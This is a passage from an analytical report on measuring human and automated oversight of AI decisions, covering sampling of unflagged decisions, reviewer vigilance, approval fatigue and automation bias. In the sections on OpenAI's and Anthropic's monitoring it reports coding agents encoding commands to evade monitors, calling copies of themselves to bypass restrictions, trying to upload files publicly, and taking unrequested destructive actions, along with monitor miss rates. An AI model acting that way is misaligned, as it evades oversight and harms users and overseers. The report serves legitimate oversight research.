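Collecting data for longer improves the estimate only slowly. In a month, the team with the 150–50 split reads 1,500 unflagged decisions, and there is a 74% chance that none of them is harmful. If none is, the team can conclude by the rule of three only that the monitor misses fewer than about 200 harmful decisions a day, which is ten times the true number. False alarms also distort the estimate at these weights. With a specificity of 99%, reviewers would wrongly judge an unflagged decision harmful about every other day, and each mistake would add 1,980 to that day's estimate. An expert should confirm any harmful decision that reviewers report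 among the unflagged ones before the team weights it.

Most monitors produce a score, and dividing decisions into score ranges is more efficient than dividing them only into flagged and unflagged. Suppose 4,000 of the unflagged decisions scored just below the threshold and contain 15 of the 20 misses. If the team splits its 50 unflagged reviews evenly between these and the other 95,000, the estimate's standard deviation falls from 200 to about 148. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) recommends this kind of stratified sampling to online platforms. It notes that a poor classifier makes the estimate less precise but cannot bias it, because a person makes the final judgment on each sampled item. Reviewers' mistakes can still bias the estimate.

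*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise describes a platform that uses a risk score only to choose which items to sample, not to judge whether they violate policy. A language model then labels the sampled items, so the platform has to keep comparing the model's labels with human judgments. The prevalence estimate gives more weight to items that more users saw, so it measures people's exposure to harmful content rather than the number of harmful items.

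### Why some reviews should stay random

If the team stopped reading unflagged decisions, those decisions would have zero probability of selection, and no weight could correct for that. The reviewers would learn that 8% of flags are right but nothing about the 20 harmful decisions that the monitor misses every day. A developer who retrained the monitor only on the reviewed cases would have no examples of its misses.

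This is a case of the selective labels problem, in which an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) gives the example of courts that use an algorithm to predict whether defendants will return for trial. The record shows whether a defendant returned only if a judge released that person, and the judge may have had reasons that aren't in the record. Medical researchers have long called a similar problem verification bias. As *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains, the measured accuracy of a diagnostic test can be wrong if only selected patients get the definitive test.

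Even when a person reviews a decision, requiring approval before the action can make it hard to find out whether the decision was right. If a reviewer refuses 50 payments, nobody may ever learn how many of them were fraudulent.

Analysts can correct for selective labels after the fact, but only under strong assumptions. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) obtains exact answers if selection is unrelated to the outcome among cases that look the same in the record, and if every kind of case has some chance of selection. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) argues that the second condition is rarely reasonable, because cases that experts always decide the same way may never appear in the data. Choosing some reviews at random satisfies both conditions, because the organisation sets each decision's chance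 of selection.

The United States Internal Revenue Service (IRS) reserves some of its tax audits for randomly selected returns. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the agency selects about 15,000 returns a year by stratified random sampling, to estimate how much tax people underreport and to discover new kinds of non-compliance. Separate audits target returns that look likely to yield money. The IRS does not use these targeted audits to estimate underreported income or to fit its main risk model.

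Henderson and colleagues treated the random tax audits from 2006 to 2014 as a complete population and simulated different ways of choosing whom to audit. Always choosing the returns with the highest predicted adjustment raised a lot of money, but it substantially biased the estimates of total underreporting. Even a small amount of random selection greatly reduced the bias. Their own method selects returns at random but favors risky ones, then weights the results. This removes the bias but makes the estimate more variable, because a single find with a large weight can shift it a lot. The method can limit this by setting a minimum probability of selection, which caps the weights.

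Critics of random tax audits object that they burden people who have paid what they owe. When an AI review team samples at random, it misses some harm that it could have caught by reading more flagged decisions. In the running example, moving the 50 reviews from unflagged to flagged decisions would include about four more harmful decisions a day. But random reviews can reveal a large failure that the monitor doesn't flag. If a software update caused 1,000 unflagged harmful decisions a day, the 50 reviews would include one about every two days, whereas a team that read only flagged decisions would see no change.

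### OpenAI's monitoring of its own coding agents

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its staff use. A language model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, read 99.9% of the traffic, including the agents' written reasoning and tool calls. The rest came mainly from custom or local set-ups. About 1,000 alerts of moderate severity went to people, so human coverage was far smaller than the model's. OpenAI found agents encoding commands to get past monitors, calling other copies of themselves to bypass restrictions, and trying to upload files to the public internet.

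OpenAI reported that the monitor flagged everything employees had independently reported, along with behaviour they had not. This is good evidence that the monitor detects what employees notice, but it doesn't measure what both missed. Suppose agents misbehave in 200 sessions, obviously in 100 and subtly in the other 100. Employees report ten of the obvious cases, and the monitor flags all 100 obvious cases and none of the subtle ones. The monitor has then flagged every case employees reported but missed half of the misbehaviour. The overlap calculation for two reviewers would put the total at 100, because it assumes that the two sources miss cases independently.

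People could find the subtle cases by reading a random sample of unflagged sessions, if those cases are common enough to appear in it. For rarer misbehaviour, a developer can plant known examples in the traffic and count how many the monitor flags, but the examples will cover only the kinds of failure someone has already thought of.

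## How reviewers' attention falls when errors are rare

The calculations so far have treated a reviewer's sensitivity as fixed, but in practice three effects can lower it. Reviewers detect less as time on a task increases (the vigilance decrement), tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare (the prevalence effect), and become habituated to repeated harmless prompts (approval fatigue). A developer who approves an agent's commands all afternoon may suffer from all three, but a remedy for one may do nothing for the others.

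### Time on task

During the Second World War, British airborne radar observers looking for German submarines missed more and more signals as their watch went on, although they were well trained and had every reason to try hard. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem. Shalev describes Mackworth's test in *Mackworth's clock is still ticking*. Participants watched a six-inch pointer that moved one step around a plain white surface every second. Twelve times in 20 minutes (1% of steps), the pointer skipped a step, and participants had to report each skip.

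*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a review of research relevant to tank crews, reports that accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then more gradually over the rest of a two-hour session. Teichner (1972), in *Predicting Human Performance III*, pooled 37 later studies of simple visual signals. When the signal was stationary, the loss was small and essentially complete in about 35 minutes. Moving signals produced larger losses, which he attributed to tired eyes. He strongly criticized his own data because few studies had properly measured how well people detected the signal before the watch began, and many averaged their results over 10 to 30 minutes, which hides the steepest part of the decline.

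These experiments probably overstate the effect of time on someone who reviews AI decisions. A skipped step lasts only a moment, so a participant who looks away misses it, whereas a command awaiting approval stays on the screen until the reviewer responds.

### Rare targets

People are more likely to miss something rare, even when they can look for as long as they like. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts the fleeting signals of vigilance experiments with a mammogram, which stays in view until the radiologist moves on. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues tested the effect of rarity with an artificial baggage-screening task. Participants missed 7% of targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

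Studies cited in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* found the effect in professionals too, both trained radiologists and American airport screeners. The targets these professionals look for are often rarer than those in Wolfe's comparison. Screening finds three or four breast cancers per 1,000 women in North America, and *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) puts the prevalence of targets in both cancer screening and airport baggage checks well below 1%. The base rate in this report's running example is 0.1%, a tenth of the lowest rate in Wolfe's comparison, so sensitivity measured on a test set in which half the cases are harmful may be much higher than reviewers' sensitivity in daily work.

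Researchers disagree about why people miss rare targets. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people became less willing to report a target when targets were rare. They made fewer correct detections and fewer false alarms, and decided more quickly that nothing was there. In eye-tracking studies, people also looked at fewer of the objects in each image. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* proposes instead that people disengage mentally when a search rarely turns anything up. A reviewer who has become too cautious about raising an alarm needs different help from one who has stopped paying attention.

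### Threshold, ability and lapses

Signal detection theory separates a person's ability to tell two kinds of case apart from their willingness to raise an alarm. In its simplest form, each decision gives the reviewer an impression of harm, x. For acceptable decisions, x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For harmful ones the mean is d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), with the same standard deviation. The reviewer flags a decision when x exceeds a threshold t. If Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, then:

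sensitivity = Φ(d′ − t)

specificity = Φ(t)

A larger d′ means better discrimination. A higher t reduces false alarms at the price of more misses, without any change in ability. If a miss costs M, a false alarm costs F, and p is the base rate, the threshold with the lowest expected cost is:

t = d′/2 + (1/d′) × ln[(1 − p)F / (pM)]

A hypothetical reviewer has d′ = 3 and considers missing a harmful decision and flagging a harmless one equally bad. When half the decisions are harmful, the best threshold is 1.5 and the reviewer misses 7% of the harmful ones. When 1% are harmful, the best threshold rises to 3.03 and the reviewer misses 51%. Wolfe's participants missed 30% at that rate, so under these assumptions a higher threshold could explain the whole prevalence effect without any loss of ability.

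This shift can even be rational. If the same reviewer read all 100,000 decisions in the running example with a threshold of 1.5, they would make about 7 misses and 6,700 false alarms. Raising the threshold to 3.80, which minimises total mistakes at a base rate of 0.1%, would give 79 misses and 7 false alarms. That is almost 99% fewer mistakes, but most of the harm gets through. If missing a harmful decision were 999 times as bad as a false alarm, the best threshold would go back to 1.5. Reviewers who are annoyed by every false alarm but never hear about the harm they miss will tend to set their threshold too high for the organisation's purposes.

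The next table shows three ways in which that reviewer's sensitivity could fall from 93% to 49%.

| State of the reviewer | Sensitivity | False alarms per 1,000 acceptable decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Attentive (d′ = 3, t = 1.5) | 93% | 67 |
| Threshold raised to 3.03 | 49% | 1 |
| Ability reduced to d′ = 1.47 | 49% | 67 |
| Reads 52% of decisions, passes the rest unread | 49% | 35 |

Reviewers may miss more errors because their attention lapses, their threshold for reporting an error rises, or their ability to detect errors falls. The detection rate cannot distinguish between these causes, which is why *Beyond detection rate* objects to relying on it alone. The false-alarm rate helps, but combinations of causes are hard to separate. In *The vigilance decrement*, Klein and Feltmate (2025) point out that someone who stops attending for part of a watch looks much like someone whose threshold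 has risen while their ability has fallen.

Early vigilance studies disagreed on which change occurs. In experiments from 1963 and 1965, Donald Broadbent and Margaret Gregory found a higher threshold and no loss of ability. Jane Mackworth and Martin Taylor found a loss of ability in 1963, using a clock hand that paused briefly. More recent evidence favours a higher threshold and lapses. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) describes one study that found all three changes, but later studies with the same method confirmed only the higher threshold and the lapses. Teichner warned that estimates of d′ and the threshold may be seriously wrong because people in vigilance experiments raise so few false alarms.

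### Repeated approval prompts

The largest test of approval fatigue in AI oversight comes from Anthropic, which published it in August 2026 to support making auto mode the default in Claude Code. In auto mode, an automated monitor decides whether most consequential actions may go ahead. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

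Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The monitor blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused 6 that it allowed, so both caught 137 and neither caught 110. If both had needed to approve each command, detection would have been 89.6%, barely better than with the monitor alone. Testers also did worse on the commands the monitor missed, where help was most needed, refusing only 5% of them compared with 15% of those it blocked.

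Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the monitor's detection rate stayed flat. We would expect this decline from approval fatigue. But fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the failure, because testers missed about 83% even near the start. They may have already had a habit of approving, or failed to understand the commands. They may also have cared little about a test environment that held none of their own work.

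The design can't separate habituation from the other two effects. Testers who had seen 50 prompts had also worked for longer, and a single dangerous command after 50 harmless ones is a rare target. Anthropic does not report whether the vendor chose the command's position at random. If the command came late in long sessions, testers who rushed through many prompts could be overrepresented in the group with the 5% rate.

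The testers' false-alarm rate would help show how well they distinguished dangerous commands from harmless ones, but Anthropic does not give it. Claude Code users reject 3% of permission prompts. If testers refused harmless commands about as often, a 5% refusal rate for dangerous commands after 50 prompts would mean they hardly distinguished between the two. This is a guess because it compares two different groups, and users may reject a prompt simply because they would rather do something else.

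A 97% approval rate for single actions does not prove that users are inattentive, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of actions if only one in 1,000 were harmful. Anthropic's comparison with plans is more informative. When Claude presents a plan before starting work, users reject it 39% of the time, 13 times as often as they reject a single action. This shows that users of the same product can be prompted to push back. However, a user can reject a plan because its approach is dull, so the 39% does not measure how often people notice a dangerous step.

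Anthropic had a commercial interest in the result and designed the comparison itself. Using other people's code also fairly clearly biased the comparison against the human reviewers, since developers presumably take more care with a database they would have to restore. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and reviewers would probably do worse with subtle ones. Willison, who has long warned about the security of coding agents, accepts that auto mode is better than constant approvals. He also notes that the monitor would have let 11% of the dangerous commands through, and wants independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about resistance to malicious instructions hidden in the material an agent reads.

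Data from real use gives some support to the experiment. Anthropic had a model grade sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained an unrequested action at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have differed in their tasks and experience. The comparison also leaves out every session that the safety systems did not flag.

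### How often the monitor blocks harmless actions

The 89% catch rate means little without the rate of wrongful blocks, because a monitor that blocked everything would have caught all 1,053 dangerous commands. The August study doesn't report that rate. The nearest figure comes from Anthropic's article on an earlier version of the monitor, which wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a test on 10,000 real tool calls by the company's own staff. At that rate, a developer whose agent took 200 harmless actions a day would see fewer than one wrongful block a day on average. A wrongful block usually causes little disruption, because the agent receives the refusal and looks for another way to do the task. A person has to step in only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

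The monitor achieves this in two stages. A fast filter, tuned to err towards blocking, wrongly flags 8.5% of harmless actions. A slower stage then reasons about every flagged action, which cuts wrongful blocks to 0.4% of harmless actions but also lets some dangerous actions through. In a set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, the filter alone missed 6.6% and the full monitor missed 17%.

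The 17% figure comes from only 52 cases, so its 95% interval is roughly 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes harmful actions that nobody noticed. The monitor's sensitivity also depends on the kind of harm. The earlier version missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside the company. A later version, strengthened after tests by the safety company Apollo Research, missed 7% of a set of synthetic attacks.

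Anthropic examined real cases that the monitor had missed. In most of them, the monitor detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. An attentive user has an advantage in such cases because they know what they meant. Anthropic acknowledges that replacing careful approval of every action with the monitor is arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends personal review of high-stakes changes to production systems. The August result compares the monitor with people who mostly do not review carefully.

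### Planted errors

Airport security services insert images of fictional weapons into X-ray scans to keep screeners alert and measure their performance. A company could likewise insert harmful-looking AI decisions among those its reviewers check. Anthropic's study in effect did this, with one planted error per session, though its purpose was to measure attention rather than improve it.

*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* summarises seven attempts by Wolfe and colleagues to reduce the prevalence effect, the tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare. The only method that raised detection of rare targets was inserting short bursts of trials in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had answered correctly. It also raised false alarms. People seem to have lowered their threshold for reporting a target, and the results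 give no reason to think that they became better at telling targets from harmless objects.

Planted errors may not help reviewers find real errors of a different kind. In one of the failed methods, researchers added targets of a common kind in the hope that people would also find more of a rare kind, but detection of the rare kind did not improve. Vigilance research supports the same conclusion, since people who monitor a display direct their attention to where signals are most likely. If a company plants only obvious file deletions, reviewers may become good at spotting deletions but no better at noticing a subtly wrong payment. Planted errors therefore need to resemble real ones closely, which is difficult for failures that nobody has yet seen.

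Planting test cases has to be compared with other uses of the same labour. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting catch trials, which are cases with a known answer, did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* is more favourable to a similar technique, although it describes the effect as stubborn and reports that most attempts to reduce it have failed.

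In the running example, the team could replace 20 of its 200 daily reviews with planted errors. It would then review only 180 real decisions, so its sensitivity would have to rise from 50% to about 56% to catch as many harmful ones as before. If sensitivity rose to 70%, the team would catch 0.126 harmful decisions a day instead of 0.1. But if that gain came entirely from a lower threshold for flagging, the false-alarm rate would rise from 1% to 3.6%, and the number of false flags from two a day to about six. This may be worthwhile where an expert can check a flag quickly.

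The better reason to plant errors may be to measure the team's sensitivity, the share of errors it catches. With twenty planted errors a day, the team could estimate its sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points after a month. It sees too few real errors to do this without planting. The estimate applies only to the kinds of error planted, and only if reviewers can't tell planted errors from real decisions.

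### Breaks, fewer prompts and automated first review

A break is a simple remedy for the vigilance decrement. In Mackworth's experiment, participants who rested for 30 minutes after their first half hour recovered completely. Klein and Feltmate describe a study in which much shorter breaks, of 30 seconds every five minutes, greatly reduced the decline in detection. Encouragement is less reliable. Mackworth telephoned some participants after an hour to urge them to try harder, and their detection rose sharply, but Klein and Feltmate attribute the improvement to the interruption, because urging people to pay attention had no effect otherwise.

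Breaks can at best restore the attention reviewers had at the start. If breaks had kept every tester in Anthropic's study at the early-session rate, detection would still have been only about 17%. Breaks also don't reduce the prevalence effect, because errors are just as rare after a rest.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue for more demanding changes. Organisations would rotate reviewers and train them to recognise fatigue, and developers would build deliberate friction into agents at important moments. They are more concerned that long use of an automated system erodes the skills and awareness of context a person needs to oversee it, in which case even a rested reviewer could do the job badly. This is a position paper and doesn't measure the effects of its proposals. The crudest kind of friction, forcing people to respond more slowly, looks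 unpromising because it was another method that failed in Wolfe's experiments.

There is better evidence for sending reviewers fewer harmless requests. *Vigilance and Target Detection* reports that people detect fewer signals when events of all kinds come faster, even if the share of events that are signals stays the same. Asking for approval of only a few consequential steps should therefore help, both by slowing the flow of requests and by making a larger share of them worth refusing. Approving one plan in place of 50 commands reduces the number of requests further. Users reject plans far more often than commands, but no one has yet measured whether they catch more harm this way. A sound plan also does not guarantee sound actions, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that experienced developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do.

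Automated first review can raise the share of harmful decisions among those that people review. Suppose a monitor reads the 100,000 decisions in the running example and blocks 89% of the harmful ones and 0.4% of the harmless ones. These two rates come from different versions of Anthropic's monitor and different tests, so the result is only an illustration. The monitor would block 489 decisions, of which 89 would be harmful. If a person reviewed only the blocked decisions, about 18% of them would be harmful instead of 0.1%, although the monitor's verdict might sway the reviewer's judgment.

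This benefit is much smaller when the monitor flags more decisions. Anthropic's fast filter on its own would flag about 8,600 decisions, including 93 of the 100 harmful ones. Only 1.1% of the flagged decisions would be harmful, which is close to the prevalence at which Wolfe's participants missed 30% of their targets.

The monitor also makes the remaining review harder. The 99,511 decisions it passed would include 11 harmful ones, or about one in 9,000. A team still needs to read a random sample of the passed decisions to learn what the monitor misses, but its reviewers would almost never find a harmful one, and they would be more likely to stop looking, both because errors are rare and out of habit. If the team plants errors, this sample is the best place for them.

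## Automation bias in reviewers' judgments

Even reviewers who are rested and read every decision can miss errors, because they usually see the system's answer before forming their own. For example, a radiologist may open a scan on which software has already outlined a suspected haemorrhage. Automation bias is the tendency to give such an answer more weight than the system's reliability or the other evidence warrants.

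### What counts as automation bias

A person who follows wrong advice makes an error of commission. *Black Box Warning* describes a study in which clinicians accepted a computer's incorrect diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. In 10% of cases, patients received unnecessary drugs as a result.

A person who overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it makes an error of omission. For example, a reviewer may check a payment less carefully after learning that the automated monitor passed it. A warning attached to the system's advice cannot prevent this error, because the system gives no advice when it flags nothing.

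The standard theory comes from Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), which covers aviation, medicine and the military. According to the summary in *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they distinguish complacency (relying on automated advice) from bias (adopting the advice without independent verification), and explain both by how people allocate their attention. When a system is usually right, people check it less and focus on something else. If this is correct, people can know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to look for them.

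Confirmation bias is more general than automation bias. People favour evidence that supports what they already believe, wherever the belief came from. A reviewer who suspects a customer of fraud may misread the file even when no AI is involved. The two biases combine when a reviewer believes the system's answer and then looks for reasons to agree with it.

Deference can also be reasonable. Suppose a system answers yes-or-no questions correctly 95% of the time, a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the probability that the system is right is:

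(0.95 × 0.20) / (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) = 83%

A reviewer with no other information should therefore defer to the system whenever they disagree. The final answers will be right 95% of the time, which is much better than the reviewer could do alone. But the reviewer will catch none of the system's errors, so the review is worthless as oversight.

Giving weight to advice improves a reviewer's judgments when the advice is right, but it also makes even a perfectly rational reviewer do worse with wrong advice than with none. This makes experiments on automation bias harder to interpret. To demonstrate bias, an experiment has to show that people trusted the advice more than its record or the contrary evidence justified.

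### Experts who receive wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. In the trial, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, which for half of the physicians contained deliberate errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

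Physicians given error-free recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those given some flawed ones. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed recommendations, it averaged about 28 points per case.

In the three flawed cases, one group received wrong advice and the other received correct advice. Some of this difference may come from correct advice helping the second group, as well as wrong advice harming the first. The trial can't show how much was harm because it had no group that worked without AI.

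*Augmentation or erosion?* summarises a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
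|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the system's suggestion was wrong, more experienced radiologists did considerably better, but even the most experienced got fewer than half of the ratings right. When the suggestion was right, the three experience groups performed almost equally well. A hospital that tested its reviewers only on cases the system handles correctly would therefore conclude that experience hardly matters.

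Recording people's own judgments before they see the advice gives a clearer measure. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated whether the proportion of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, saw an AI system's estimate, and then answered again. In 560 assessments, they changed their answer to agree with the AI 67 times. These changes introduced more mistakes (38) than they corrected (29). Time pressure did not change how often the experts abandoned correct answers, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

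*Stuck on Suggestions* reports those 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7%. In a trial reported in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists adopted a harmful AI error in only 12 of 5,264 readings (0.2%). But the model was wrong in only 120 of those readings, so the rate among readings with wrong advice was 10%. The 10% figure is the one that matters for oversight, because the 0.2% figure would fall whenever the model improved, even if the pathologists checked it less carefully.

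### The effort of correcting an answer

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, ran a much larger experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether a figure attributed to an AI was correct, as in "The 2020 Scope 3 emissions are 533, according to the AI". The researchers had written these statements themselves. They randomly varied whether workers had to supply the right value after rejecting a figure, whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong, and whether the most accurate tenth of workers would earn a bonus. They measured performance on the other seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

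Workers who had to supply the right value rejected fewer figures, so they missed more errors but made fewer needless corrections. Their accuracy was slightly higher (68% compared with 66%), but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for workers' characteristics. In signal detection terms, the extra effort seems to have raised workers' threshold for reporting an error without reducing their ability to recognise one. This is a disadvantage wherever a missed error does more harm than a needless correction. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the answers and another correct them.

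Attitudes to AI also predicted performance. A week earlier, 1,230 of the workers had completed a survey about AI. Those who viewed AI more favourably missed more errors and were less accurate overall, though they made fewer needless corrections. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their better results. Still, the finding is a reason not to leave review entirely to the people who built a system, who probably think well of it.

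Some of the missed errors had little to do with deference to the AI. Workers caught 82% of misspelt or invented figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of errors that required an understanding of the accounting rules. One correct figure looked wrong to anyone who didn't know those rules, and 79% of workers rejected it, though anyone who automatically trusted the AI would have accepted it. The experiment had no group that worked without AI suggestions, so it can't show how many errors the suggestions caused.

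### Checking an answer after seeing it

A reviewer with enough time can investigate the system's answer instead of just accepting or rejecting it. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two studies of how well this works. The questions each had two possible answers and covered law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. Participants knew that the AI was usually but not always right.

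In the first study, 192 people each answered four questions, discussed them with OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and could then change their answers. Their accuracy rose from 55% before the discussion to 71% after it, still below the 75% (three of four) that the model scored on its own.

In the second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half of the freelancers also received a list the model had written of things to look up. The list did not help, as those who received it scored 73% and the others scored 74%.

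Participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research, even when it was wrong. If people search fairly, evidence should on average reduce their confidence in a wrong answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute the increase to confirmation bias, since participants may have become more confident whenever they found support for any part of the model's argument. The available sources may also be misleading on the questions GPT-4 got wrong. Later participants received a $15 bonus for each correct answer, but this did not prevent the increase.

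A separate group of ten people did the same research without seeing any AI answer. They also averaged 73%, but their scores varied far more, with a standard deviation of 12 points compared with 4 for those who saw only GPT-4's answer. The best two scored 90% and 88%, both higher than anyone among the 106 people in the main study, and the worst two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to be sure, but seeing the answer seems to have moved the scores of both strong and weak reviewers towards the model's accuracy.

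Using several reviewers helps less if they make the same mistakes. If each person had answered every question independently with a 74% chance of success, their scores would have had a standard deviation of about 6 points by chance alone. The actual figure of 4 suggests that people tended to be right and wrong on the same questions. Beck and colleagues similarly warn that agreement between people who saw the same AI suggestion can overstate the quality of their work. If two reviewers tend to miss the same errors, an estimate of missed errors based on the overlap between their flags will be too low.

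### When review improves on the system

Suppose a system gives the wrong answer to a yes-or-no question with probability e, and the reviewer's verdict is final. With sensitivity s and specificity c, accuracy after review is (1 − e)c + es. This is higher than the system's own accuracy, 1 − e, only if:

es > (1 − e)(1 − c)

The left side is the share of all answers that the reviewer corrects, and the right side is the share that the reviewer changes from right to wrong. In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the model was wrong on 192 of 768 questions, and participants reached the right answer on 72 of those (s = 37.5%). Their overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they also rejected about 100 of the model's 576 right answers. The 72 corrections overstate participants' skill, because in 20 of them the model switched to the right answer during the discussion and argued for it.

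The condition becomes much harder to meet as systems improve. In the running example, where only about 5% of flags are correct, a reviewer with the final say would reject about 20 good decisions for each harmful one they corrected. Such review is worthwhile only if allowing a harmful decision is more than about 20 times as bad as rejecting a good one, or if someone else checks the reviewer's flags.

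People improve on a system most reliably when they have information it lacks. A meta-analysis of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024), which Recchia and colleagues summarise, found that combinations of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. When people alone did better than the AI alone, however, the combination usually outperformed both.

In an earlier, more encouraging experiment by Bowman and colleagues (2022), people who talked to a language model did better than people alone or the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that, on factual questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. They suggest that people succeeded partly by answering the questions they already knew and deferring to the model on the rest. This strategy requires no ability to judge the model's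 arguments, and it will stop working when the model knows everything the reviewer knows.

Expertise and realistic tasks also seem to reduce automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found evidence of the bias in nine studies and no evidence of it in four. In those four, experts worked on tasks that suited their expertise, whereas many of the other studies used online workers with no stake in the outcome. The survey suggests that lack of incentive explains much of the bias, but it can't be the whole explanation, since the radiologists in Dratsch's study showed bias despite being experts on a familiar task, and bonuses made no consistent difference to the online workers in Beck's experiment.

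Experts can also trust a system too little. In a 2024 trial described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians diagnosed written cases with or without a language model. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. But the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it, so those with access ignored or misused a good deal of correct advice. Telling these physicians to be more sceptical of the model would probably have lowered their scores.

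Doctors may copy little of an AI's output in real consultations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* compared notes by physicians who received a chatbot's report on the patient with notes by those who did not, and a classifier could barely tell them apart. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether doctors noticed the errors in the reports they received.

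### Discriminatory outcomes

Lawmakers often rely on human review to prevent a system from treating groups unequally. For this to work, reviewers have to overturn a larger share of the wrong decisions against the disadvantaged group. Suppose a system rejects 200 of 1,000 applicants in group A and 250 of 1,000 equally qualified applicants in group B. If reviewers overturn 20% of the rejections in both groups, 160 and 200 remain, and members of group B are still 25% more likely to be rejected. If reviewers are more sympathetic to group A and overturn 30% of its rejections but still 20% of group B's, 140 and 200 remain, and the gap widens to 43%, even though each overturned rejection may look justified on its own.

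In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online participants to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or get arrested before trial, and showed some of them a computer's risk score. When participants saw the score, their predictions were still less accurate than the score alone. Using it also led them to predict higher risk for Black defendants and lower risk for white defendants. The participants were not judges, so the size of the effect may differ in court, but the experiment shows that people can add a racial disparity when using a score meant to help them.

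Later work gives little reason to expect reviewers to correct a system's bias without help. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate.

*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) reports the more hopeful finding that explanations about fairness made people's decisions fairer. Participants were given AI recommendations and made parole decisions about people of different races and sexes. The finding supports giving reviewers such explanations, but it does not show whether adding a reviewer makes outcomes fairer than the system's own decisions. The experiment also measured automation bias by how often participants agreed with the AI, which counts agreement with good recommendations as bias.

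An organisation that relies on review to reduce discrimination should therefore compare each group's outcomes before and after review. It cannot tell from the reviewers' good intentions or the number of decisions they overturn whether the gap between groups has narrowed.

### Remedies

The most obvious remedy, asking reviewers to judge a case before they see the system's answer, does not remove the bias. The experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* had already committed to the 38 correct answers they abandoned. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues, also cited in *AI Consilium*, tested AI as a first opinion and as a second opinion. Both arrangements improved physicians' diagnoses compared with conventional resources, but physicians working with the AI were not clearly better than the AI alone.

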